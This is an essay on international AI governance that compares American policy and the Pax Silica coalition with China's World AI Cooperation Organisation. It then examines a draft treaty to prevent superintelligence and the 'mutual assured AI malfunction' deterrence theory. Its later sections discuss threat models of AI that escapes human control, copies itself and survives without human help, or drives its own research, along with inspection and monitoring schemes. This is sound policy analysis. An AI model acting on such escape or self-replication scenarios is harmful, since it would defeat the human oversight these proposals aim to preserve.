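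Kratsios argued in a speech that broad over-regulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and raises the risk that rulers will use AI for tyranny and conquest. He also called "so-called existential risk" an ideological fixation that held back progress. He wanted cooperation among sovereign nations instead of a central authority, and offered to help partners build their own AI systems with American technology. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a supportive commentary, took the speech to mean that the United States would lead in AI "in perpetuity". He did not say that, although he did want American AI to become the global "gold standard".

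The administration accepted some role for the UN. The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump proposed an AI system to help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention and said the UN could play a constructive role, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. American diplomats later said they would cooperate with "like-minded nations" and promote their own approach in international forums.

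In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios repeated the rejection but spent more time on what America could offer. He defined "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best technology for the benefit of one's people. He said complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic for any country, but strategic autonomy was achievable. New India Abroad's *U.S. rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* lists the help he announced: finance from several American agencies and a new World Bank fund, a Tech Corps of volunteers to work on public services, and a programme to include partners' leading AI companies in American export packages. He also complained that the UN's Global Dialogue maintained "a general atmosphere of fear". Daily Tribune's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance* reports his view that a focus on speculative risks protected established companies and kept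 developing countries out of the AI economy.

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, gave the fullest defence of relying on American technology. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (2026), he criticised the UN for encouraging every country to have its own computers, data and models. He imagined forty governments each paying for a national AI champion that duplicated the other thirty-nine, in markets too small to support even one. Meanwhile, American firms would invent the next generation of products. He thought a country should measure its sovereignty by its ability to create something new.

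Helberg's example was 5G mobile networks. The United States had no major manufacturer of core network equipment, so its companies bought it from trusted allies and concentrated on cloud computing, software and AI. He argued that other countries could now do something similar by contributing minerals, talent or capital and buying the rest. Each would keep what its own firms and institutions learned from using the technology.

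The message became less consistent in the autumn of 2026. On 1 September, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported a White House official's statement that Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. The G20 leaders were due to meet in Miami in December. On 19 November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was almost completely good but had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. He sounded more cautious than Kratsios had at the Security Council, but was no more willing to accept international rules. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted his refusal with Xi's position at the same meeting.

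### What Pax Silica offers, asks and binds

Helberg is also the architect of Pax Silica. Its name recalls the Pax Romana, the long peace under Roman rule, and Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* found some irony in the name. The State Department said the coalition aimed to reduce dependence on suppliers that could use it to coerce, protect the materials and skills behind AI, and let aligned nations develop and use the technology on a large scale. The department called the coalition a partnership that "is not about isolating others", according to The Tribune's *US forms Pax Silica with allies*.

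The coalition has produced three main texts. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) includes the full founding declaration, and the ministry's *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* contains the text of the June 2026 AI Opportunity Statement. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes the third, the ten-country agreement of November 2026.

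| Text | What it offers | What it asks | What it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | An effort to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology | Fewer excessive dependencies, action against dumping and overcapacity, cooperation in protecting sensitive technology | Nothing; it has no deadlines, penalties or procedure for disputes |
| AI Opportunity Statement | Joint research, cross-border investment, wider access to compute | Support for regulation that promotes growth and innovation | Nothing; members "support", "aim", "plan" and "seek" |
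| San Francisco Declaration | A common framework for identifying and protecting key technology and infrastructure | Stronger enforcement of national controls | No immediate trade restrictions; five proposed working groups |

The founding declaration and the AI Opportunity Statement do not mention China or forbid members to join another organisation. Their wording is loose enough for governments with very different laws to sign. A strict regulator could endorse "pro-innovation" rules in good faith, since hardly any government claims to oppose innovation. The San Francisco Declaration is more practical, and the State Department described it as giving the coalition a common baseline "and a path to act on it". But Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) noted that the declaration imposed no immediate trade restrictions.

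Some critics call the coalition too weak, and others call it too exclusive. Bean defends it in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* but lists complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out important countries such as Canada and Mexico. In China, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the coalition an "exclusive small circle" that was blockading the AI supply chain.

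The offer of access matters more than the formal duties. The founding declaration promises an effort to supply "trusted partners" but does not define trust or name anyone to judge it. In practice each supplier decides for itself, and the largest supplier is the United States. A member could therefore lose access without breaking any rule and have no procedure for appeal. This gives Washington considerable influence over members that the declaration does not legally bind.

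### Whether American policy leaves room for other centres

Refusing global governance is compatible with a plural order. Kratsios's argument even supports one, because he said in New Delhi that AI governance "must be local" and serve the needs of particular people. That principle would allow the EU to regulate as strictly as it likes within its own market, and other states to set up a world organisation in Shanghai.

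Pressing G20 members not to create new oversight bodies goes further, since it concerns what other governments may build together. But the United States belongs to the G20, and any member may argue against giving the group new functions. The United States would reject pluralism if it punished other members for setting up the same body outside the G20, but Stan's report describes only pressure, not penalties.

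Trump's words in Shenzhen are harder to judge because news reports quote them differently. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quoted him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" or anything that would stifle AI, and adding that "we won't allow that to happen". Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) had "robust" instead of "globalist". If he said "globalist", he may only have been refusing to obey a world authority, but "robust" could have been a threat to stop other governments from regulating strictly, which would directly challenge the EU. Washington's treatment of governments that regulate strictly is a safer guide to its policy than one disputed word.

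Unchallenged technological dominance could weaken a plural order without any threats. Other centres could keep the legal right to decide, but American products might already have settled most of the practical questions. A ministry that buys a complete American system may also adopt its security tests and technical standards, because writing different ones would be expensive. The centre would then fail the second test of stability, which is whether it decides for itself. The executive order on exports makes this kind of adoption a stated aim, since it promotes American governance models along with the technology.

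A demand for exclusive loyalty would be a clearer rejection of pluralism. Neither the founding declaration nor the AI Opportunity Statement contains one, and Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, although it reportedly faces requests to choose between them. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States also moved to restrict several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips. This too is a condition on American technology, not a penalty for following Chinese rules. But such conditions could become hard to distinguish from penalties if Washington began to treat membership of a Chinese-led body as a security risk in itself.

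The administration would answer that countries are free to refuse its technology and gain most by accepting it. This argument has considerable merit, since dozens of small national models would probably waste money, and a government can use an American system while keeping its own laws on privacy or employment. New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot* also reports a speech in which Helberg presented Pax Silica as a way to outcompete coercive systems "without becoming them".

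But in the same speech Helberg warned that "dependency is vulnerability". He meant dependence on untrustworthy suppliers, yet a country that relies on American chips and models is also vulnerable if relations with Washington worsen. The 5G comparison does not remove this worry, because American companies could choose among several friendly manufacturers, and the United States was too important a customer and ally for any of them to coerce. Kazakhstan had no such leverage while it waited for its American export licence. Access to the best technology may make such a country richer and more capable but less free to disagree with its supplier.

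### Whether the United States fills the leader's role

Middlebury's *Hegemonic stability theory*, a college reference page, describes a hegemon as a state with the capacity and the will to lead. The United States plainly has the capacity. If the benefits of monitoring were proportional to computing power, it would receive about 75 of the total benefit of 100 in the invented example, and should be willing to pay the whole cost of 60 alone. Computing power is a crude guide to who would benefit, but the theory still needs an explanation for why the United States has not offered to pay.

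Officials' statements suggest two reasons. Kratsios dismisses existential risk, which implies that he sees little benefit in international governance. Trump has repeatedly warned that such governance could hold America back in its race with China, which suggests that he also fears losing America's lead. Hegemonic stability theory does little to explain the second reason, because the leader it describes usually has no rival close enough to gain from its restraint.

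The United States has not always been so reluctant. According to CSIS, the country endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019, helped to found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020 and led a UN resolution on AI in 2024. CSIS thought the later US withdrawal left a leadership vacuum that China seemed ready to fill. In Kindleberger's terms, the United States now looks more like it did in the 1930s, when it could have stabilised the world economy but chose not to, than when it helped to build the post-war institutions. On this reading, the theory predicts trouble for the present order and does not support the idea that American dominance will stabilise it.

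A defender of the administration could reply that America supplies other things, mainly access to technology. That access is valuable, but it is not a public good, because the supplier can refuse to sell. The money for common projects is also small so far. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports a proposed fund of $250 million and raises the question of how the members will finance and monitor their commitments. The fund would be less than 0.25% of what private American investors put into AI in 2024.

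The reply is stronger on security. If export controls and the San Francisco Declaration keep dangerous technology away from terrorists or reckless governments, countries outside the coalition benefit too, whether or not they help to pay. Trump's proposal on biological weapons would also provide a public good if it worked. These policies fit the coercive version of the theory fairly well, because the United States decides who may have the technology and presses its partners to help enforce the decision. They protect much less against an accident at an American company or an American government that misuses its own systems. Against these dangers, other states would need common rules that also applied to the United States, and the administration refuses to accept any.

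Without A, the other three states in the example can still pay for anything that costs them less than 50. Similarly, the UN runs a scientific panel and an annual conference on AI, which are cheap, despite American opposition. International monitoring of dangerous AI development would cost much more and would require states to reveal secrets, and no existing body provides it. American refusal may not be the only reason, since few of the governments that spoke in Geneva asked for a forum to deal with such dangers.

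## China's case for sovereign equality and a new world organisation

China's government presents itself as the opposite of a hegemon. Its officials argue that every state has an equal right to develop AI and to govern it in its own way, that no country should monopolise the technology, and that governments should settle common questions mainly at the UN. They add that developing countries have had too little say, and they offer the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) as a partial remedy.

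### How the position developed

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a year after the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The initiative declared that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposed exclusive groups that held other countries back and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. It said that companies selling AI abroad should respect the buying country's sovereignty and laws. It also called for testing AI according to risk and keeping it under human control, and supported talks within the UN on an international institution.

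In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai, three days after the White House published a plan for winning the AI race. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The Chinese plan was more practical than the 2023 initiative. It promoted digital infrastructure, open-source software, training for developing countries and common technical standards, and it backed the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue.

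Li proposed a world organisation for AI at the same conference. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, described the proposal as an answer to the Global South's call to bridge the digital divide. According to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), Xi promoted it to Asia-Pacific leaders that November, and preparations were under way by June 2026, when the government published a white paper on global governance. In July Xi announced in Shanghai that the organisation had come into being. China issued a position paper on digital sovereignty the same month.

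Chinese and American officials both praise sovereignty but mean different things by it. For Kratsios, a country is sovereign in AI if it owns and uses the best technology for its people's benefit. In the Chinese sense, sovereignty is mainly a government's authority to decide what technology may do on its territory, without outside interference. A poor state can have this authority without any advanced chips, so the principle is easy to accept but does little to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers.

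The principle also protects governments better than it protects people. If each state may choose its own path, other states have little standing to object when a government uses AI to censor or watch its citizens. This may help explain why the Group of 77 and China left human rights out of their joint statement in Geneva. The omission will make China's approach more attractive to some governments and less attractive to others.

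China is less committed to having many international bodies than its talk of national paths suggests. Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in a state newspaper, criticised AI governance as slow, unrepresentative and badly fragmented. Ostrom and her followers would not regard having several overlapping bodies as a fault in itself. China's ideal is closer to many sovereign governments meeting in one universal forum. Yet China has added another organisation, WAICO, to a system it considers fragmented, and it needs to explain how WAICO will support the UN without competing with it.

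### What the founding treaty creates

According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), the treaty establishes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its stated aim is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". WAICO is not a UN agency, so the General Assembly cannot appoint its head or correct its decisions. The UN's central place therefore depends on what WAICO's members choose to do.

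Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) sets out three priorities:

- **Capacity-building.** Members would exchange policies, train people, do joint research and widen access to AI technology and services.
- **Industrial cooperation.** The organisation would match countries that need technology with countries that can supply it, and encourage shared open-source projects.
- **Support for the UN.** Members would help to carry out the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation, and the UN's development goals.

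Most of this is assistance and trade, whereas the earlier plan focused more on rules. When China first proposed the organisation, the senior diplomat Ma Zhaoxu said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, as Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reported. Rule-making is still part of the plan. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards and making different systems work together among WAICO's main functions. If members adopt those standards, WAICO could become a governance centre, but it has not yet opened and for now is closer to a development agency.

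The agreement also covers the organisation's organs, decision-making and membership, but neither Xinhua nor the ministry explained how members would vote or who would pay. These details will largely determine what "sovereign equality" means in practice.

| Voting rule | Existing example | A small member's power | China's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | UN General Assembly | Could outvote China with 19 of the other 37 members | One vote in 38, plus whatever influence its money brings |
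| Consensus | Shanghai Cooperation Organisation | Could block any decision | Could block any decision |
| Votes weighted mainly by financial stake | Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank | Very little alone | At the bank, about 26% of votes, enough to block decisions that need 75% |

Consensus would treat members as formally equal, but it would also let China veto any rule it disliked. Majority voting would be a stronger sign of equality, provided that the organisation could act on a vote China had lost. Its ability to do so would depend partly on how it was funded. If China supplied most of the budget through voluntary contributions, it could fund the projects it wanted and let the others lapse. Regular contributions from every member would give the secretariat more independence, but poorer members might doubt that membership was worth the expense.

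A state that can leave an organisation at short notice risks little by joining, but it can also escape any burdensome duty by leaving. To get members to comply with demanding standards, an organisation would probably need a longer notice period or benefits that members would be sorry to lose.

### How many states have joined

By mid-August, a month after the signing ceremony, WAICO had 38 founding members. China's foreign ministry gave the same number on 9 November, according to Xinhua, and said it hoped more countries would join. So the early rush of signatures had slowed or stopped, although countries that joined later might not count as founders.

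A signature usually shows only that a government intends to join. The treaty binds a state once it formally consents, by ratification or an equivalent step such as acceptance. Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reported on 18 November that Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, had signed a decree accepting the agreement after China ratified it. The decree requires the Russian foreign ministry to notify China's government, which suggests that China keeps the official record of who has joined.

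Two approvals from 38 signatories in four months is a reasonable rate, since parliaments often take years to approve treaties. But these two governments have strong political reasons to hurry. Approval by Brazil or Indonesia would be better evidence of broad support, because each has close ties with both China and Western countries.

A low threshold for entry into force could let WAICO start long before most signatories ratify. China has founded an organisation this way before. The International Organization for Mediation, based in Hong Kong, needed only three ratifications, and its convention took effect about three months after it was signed in May 2025. If WAICO did the same, it could have a headquarters and staff while most of its signatories had no legal duties to it.

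### Why states with little AI capacity join

In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Only seven countries belonged to all of them. The G7 does not take applications, and the OECD expects new members to meet its standards before they join. WAICO, by contrast, invited governments to sign as founders, and Ma had promised that any willing government could join.

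Training is probably the most useful part of the offer for the poorest members. With even a few engineers who could test models, a ministry would rely less on its suppliers' claims. China began such work before WAICO existed. In 2024 it promised courses for developing countries and sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building, which passed by consensus with American support.

Infrastructure is harder to provide. Many countries lack reliable electricity and data centres, let alone advanced chips, and American export controls have left China itself short of the best chips. It can still supply networks, cloud services, less advanced hardware and open-weight models, whose published parameters let others run and modify them. For a health ministry that wants to translate leaflets or read X-rays, a cheap model that runs on modest equipment may be more useful than waiting for access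 to the best American one.

Members also take on few obligations. Xinhua reported that membership would not affect cooperation with third parties or bring "unnecessary" limits on a country's AI development. A small state gains a vote, some training and perhaps cheaper technology in exchange for a signature and a possible membership fee. The number of members is therefore a poor measure of loyalty to China, since a government could sign either because it admires China's approach or because nobody else had offered it anything.

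Keohane's theory would predict that WAICO's future depends on whether it delivers these benefits. If it mainly holds conferences in its first few years, many governments may stop sending senior officials, though they would be unlikely to leave.

### The dispute over Chinese influence

Wong and Fedasiuk argued in May 2026 that the organisation would spread Chinese influence and standards. Technical standards are the most likely way for this to happen. A standard might specify how a system must record its decisions or how two products exchange data. Companies whose products already meet it save money, because only their competitors have to redesign. Governments without their own engineers often adopt international standards unchanged. Chinese companies saw this advantage years ago and proposed standards for facial recognition at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency whose standards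 many developing countries use.

Training can have a similar effect without any secret plan. Officials trained by Chinese instructors on Chinese systems will find those systems easier to buy and regulate later. Once a ministry has stored its data in one company's cloud and written its procedures around that company's tools, changing supplier is expensive. The United States hopes for the same result from its export programme. An objection to influence in general therefore applies to both countries, and the objection to WAICO is strongest for people who think Chinese influence is worse than American influence, perhaps because of how China's government uses AI at home.

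Chinese officials reply that WAICO is open to all, respects the UN Charter and leaves members free to work with others. They accuse Washington of exclusivity instead, and a state newspaper called its coalition a small circle. The officials are right about the terms of entry, but they do not answer the point about standards, because an open organisation may spread one country's standards further than a closed one.

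The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank offers some evidence for each side. When China proposed it, American officials feared that it would lower lending standards and urged allies to stay out. Britain, Germany, Australia and others joined anyway, and the bank later financed many projects jointly with the World Bank under rules much like the World Bank's. But in 2023 its Canadian communications chief, Bob Pickard, resigned and alleged that the Communist Party dominated the bank from within. The bank denied this, and Canada suspended ties with it.

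The bank had large Western shareholders from the beginning, and lenders who cared about its credit rating. WAICO has neither, so outsiders would find it harder to restrain Chinese influence there. But its members are too varied to be simply a group of Chinese allies. Brazil and Indonesia signed, as well as Russia, Belarus and Iran.

If China did control WAICO's decisions, WAICO would not meet the definition of a governance centre, because it would need another body's permission to act, and the centre would be the Chinese government. Early signs of independence would include a secretariat with senior staff from several countries, training on systems from more than one supplier, and a decision made over China's opposition. WAICO has not operated long enough to show any of these.

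### Whether WAICO leaves room for other centres

On paper, WAICO meets the test applied to American policy in the previous section, because its members may cooperate with anyone. Several already follow other centres. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024, Brazil has endorsed the OECD's principles, and Kazakhstan belongs to Pax Silica.

China's conduct outside AI gives more reason for doubt. In 2020 Australia called for an independent international inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. China then put heavy duties on Australian barley and wine and restricted several other goods. It cited dumping and technical faults, but few people in Australia believed the timing was a coincidence. A WAICO member might fear similar treatment if it called for an inquiry into an accident at a Chinese AI company.

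China can also put pressure on technology supply chains because it refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and chipmaking equipment. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need Chinese licences to export some products containing even small amounts of these materials, but it suspended most of the new rules weeks later after talks with the United States. China justified the controls on national security grounds, as the United States does for its chip controls. They are hard to reconcile with the 2023 initiative's opposition to technological monopolies and to the disruption of supply chains. But they were conditions on China's own goods, and China did not impose them because other states had followed a rival's AI rules, so by the standard applied to American chip controls they do not amount to rejecting pluralism.

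### Whether WAICO constrains China

The promise that membership will bring no unnecessary limits applies to China as well as to Togo. Togo does not build frontier AI, so the promise to it has almost no effect on the rest of the world. But the same promise could leave China, the organisation's most powerful member, free to develop whatever it likes. None of WAICO's three priorities includes inspecting laboratories, testing frontier models before release or investigating accidents.

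China regulates AI at home, where companies must assess the security of many public chatbots before registering them. Those rules may prevent some harm abroad, but China's government wrote them and can change them without asking WAICO. At the UN, China supports an advisory scientific panel and a Dialogue that makes no rules. It can therefore put the UN at the centre of AI governance and still accept no outside authority over its own models, which in practice is close to the American position.

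There is an economic reason to expect this. In the invented example of a monitoring system that costs 60 and brings benefits worth 100, if states again benefit in proportion to their computing power, China would gain about 15, and all states other than the United States, including China, would gain 25 in total. That is less than the system costs, so they would have no reason to pay for it without the Americans, whereas training courses are cheap and win friends. China may also worry that limits on its own companies would help American ones. Xi called for cooperation on AI safety when he met Trump and other leaders in Shenzhen in November, but an organisation without the United States cannot give either country much assurance about the other.

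## The case that the two strongest states must first bind or deter each other

Some AI safety researchers think the most dangerous AI work needs a single arrangement between the United States and China, whatever other bodies exist. They are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Their proposals leave ordinary matters such as privacy, biased algorithms and product safety to the bodies that handle them now. One group wants a treaty with inspections. Another expects a standoff in which each power avoids trying to dominate through AI because it expects its rivals to disable any project that tries.

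### Why one hold-out matters

When one country cuts its emissions, the climate benefits a little even if others do nothing, which is partly why Ostrom thought small efforts were worthwhile. The benefits of restraint on superintelligence may not add up in this way. If ten countries refrain from building a system that could escape human control and an eleventh builds it, all eleven face the consequences.

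Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, compare this with nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired them, but most people still credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states down. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence outside a treaty would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

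Developers will also disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes on human-level general AI in 37 countries. People who dismissed safety concerns ran several of these programmes.

The argument depends on how bad the worst outcome could be. Scher and colleagues believe that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt. In a 2023 survey, 38 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more, assuming AI comes to outperform people at every task. But if the likely harms are serious and local, like those of most industrial accidents, a country that regulates well can protect its own people whatever others do, and the case for a single arrangement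 largely disappears. Officials who dismiss existential risk, as Kratsios does, have little reason to want one.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues wrote out a full treaty in fifteen articles, with numbers that they describe as best guesses for negotiators to revise.

| Articles | Subject | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| I–II | Purpose and definitions | No member may build superintelligence or take steps that materially advance towards it |
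| III | Government | An Executive Council of the United States and China oversees a technical body |
| IV | Training | A ban on the largest training runs; approval and monitoring for medium-sized ones |
| V–VII | Chips | Large clusters operate only in declared, monitored sites; authorities track all new AI chips |
| VIII–IX | Research | Limits on research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train |
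| X | Detection | National intelligence, protection for whistleblowers, inspections of suspected sites |
| XI–XII | Disputes and enforcement | Answers to complaints within five days; sanctions, and force as a last resort |
| XIII–XV | Review, revision and withdrawal | Tests of permitted models; amendment by the Council; a year's notice to leave |

The number of arithmetic operations used to train a model is a rough guide to how capable it will be. Article IV would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Developers had already exceeded this limit by 2025, when the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had taken about three times as many. Further training of existing models would be limited to 10²³ operations. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to disclose its code and data, use only approved techniques and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.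 Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for work such as medical AI and self-driving cars.

The limit on unsupervised chips is based on how long training would take. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, need roughly a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Anyone could therefore own that many without supervision and still find it impractical to train a forbidden model. But better methods keep reducing the operations needed for a given level of capability. If they cut the number to a third each year, the historical rate Scher and colleagues use, two years of progress would shorten the two-year run to about 81 days. This is why they would also restrict research, although they concede that doing so is normally a bad idea.

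The United States and China would initially be the only members of the Executive Council. They would have to agree on every new policy, so neither could loosen the rules alone. Either could also veto the technical body's decisions. The head of that body could change some limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it.

Because the two governments do not trust each other, each would have several ways to check on the other. Members would have 120 days to register their large clusters and bring them into declared sites. Inspectors there could install cameras, measure power use and rerun declared work to see whether the results matched. Operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not verify. American and Chinese officials would also place auditors in the riskiest organisations and interview AI researchers,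 around 5,000 of whom work at the leading companies. The technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments, which would keep using their own satellites and spies.

The rules for suspected secret sites have a serious gap. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council had approved the visit by consensus. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections on their own territory, and they would be the only countries able to do so, even though their secret projects matter most. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no state can block an inspection alone under that treaty, because stopping one takes a three-quarters majority of its council. A refusal would at least make the other side more suspicious.

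Other states would have strong reasons to join, because only members could own large clusters of AI chips, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. A departing member would have to give up its large clusters or make them permanently unusable. If any state, member or not, tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and ultimately attack the project. This part of the plan openly rules out pluralism, because no country could follow a rival centre that permitted the forbidden work. On other AI questions, states could follow whichever centre they liked.

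Scher and colleagues admit that neither government wants such a treaty yet, and that it would mean giving up useful AI as well as America's lead. They suggest that the two powers could start by setting up hotlines, exchanging information about large data centres and promising not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

### How governments could lose the option

Starting with small steps makes sense only if governments can still take the large ones later. In *The Closing Window*, another MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) identifies fifteen developments that could make restraint much harder or impossible, and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

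| Area | Difficult or almost impossible to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production | Chip owners learn to evade monitoring |
| Training limits | Developers spread training over many small clusters; limits on research fail; better methods or a new kind of AI need far less computing power | None |
| Dangerous models | Developers build them, release them, or release models that can copy themselves and survive without human help | None |
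| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI; more countries build frontier AI, or fewer align with the two leading powers | Companies lobby against limits; states refuse inspections; leaders are unwilling to enforce the rules |

Restraint is much easier before a dangerous model exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, but a few chips can run the finished model. The leading open-weight models take up about one terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to monitor what people did with even small clusters.

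According to the draft treaty, existing models were not yet capable enough to require this, but that judgement dates from August 2025. By October 2026, AI coding agents had such a large role in AI engineering that Rendall and colleagues thought AI had arguably begun to accelerate its own progress. If so, a treaty signed now would need more intrusive checks than the draft describes. Training methods may also be improving faster than the draft assumes. Barnett cites estimates that these improvements reduce the required operations by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At 60, the two-year run on sixteen chips would take twelve days after one year of progress.

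Most of the reversible problems are political. A government that refuses foreign inspectors today could admit them in five years, but by then there might be nothing useful left for them to inspect. Barnett thinks nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and so recommends acting early.

Some of Barnett's recommendations conflict with what weaker states want. Barnett proposes that governments limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing power from a few large providers, whose data centres are easier to track. A country that wanted a modest data centre of its own might have to depend on a foreign one. Barnett also sees a world with more independent states as an obstacle, because Washington and Beijing could no longer bring their partners into an agreement. So independence, which helps a plural order last, could make the most dangerous AI harder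 to restrain.

### The standoff as an alternative to a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that a voluntary halt would last, because armed forces want the capabilities it would prohibit and each side would suspect the other of cheating. They expect fear to work better, and call their theory mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack because the other could still destroy it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt formerly headed Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they wrote the paper.

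Suppose the United States seems close to building superintelligence. If it loses control of the system, China is in danger along with everyone else. If it keeps control, it may gain a decisive strategic advantage, and China's survival would then depend on American goodwill. Either way, China has a reason to disable the project before it succeeds. American leaders can foresee this, so they either hold back or let China see that they are not seeking dominance. The same reasoning applies if China is ahead, and other capable powers such as Russia may also threaten the leading state.

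Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival finishes its AI project, rather than retaliating after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) therefore compares MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists by default, but that governments need to keep it stable. They want each power to make clear what would provoke it and how its response would escalate. They also want large data centres to be far from cities and unfortified. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar choice in 1972, when they limited missile defences so that both would remain vulnerable. Inspections would help each side tell a data centre that runs ordinary chatbots from one used in a bid for dominance.

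The two proposals have much in common. The draft treaty allows force as a last resort, and Hendrycks and Khoja believe threats could lead to inspections and enforceable agreements. The proposals differ mainly on whether the agreement or the threat has to come first.

### Detection, escalation and credibility

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the theory into three claims and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

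1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
2. China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
3. The United States will back down instead of risking a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. The inputs are one analyst's guesses, but every claim has to hold, so even someone who gave each one 80 per cent would get only 51 per cent overall.

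Deterrence works only if rivals can detect dangerous progress and interrupt it before anyone builds a smarter-than-human system, as David Abecassis points out in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). He argues that the final stage might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months or years, and that inspections could make an earlier limit enforceable. But Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than missiles and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. The two states could easily disagree about how close a project is to success.

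The two states might also disagree about what should provoke a response. Wildeford and Delaney observe in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at AI research that AI systems carry out with no human involvement. Delaney thinks a country could approach even this line by small steps, without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can work too. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested where the limit lies. But that threat concerns a single dramatic act. When a rival automates its research gradually, waiting another month may always seem safer than attacking.

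An attack could start a war between nuclear powers. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, have warned that poor intelligence could lead a government to strike too early. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over activity that looks harmless. But they add that leaders who saw a rival's AI improving itself so fast that they could not catch up might still take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

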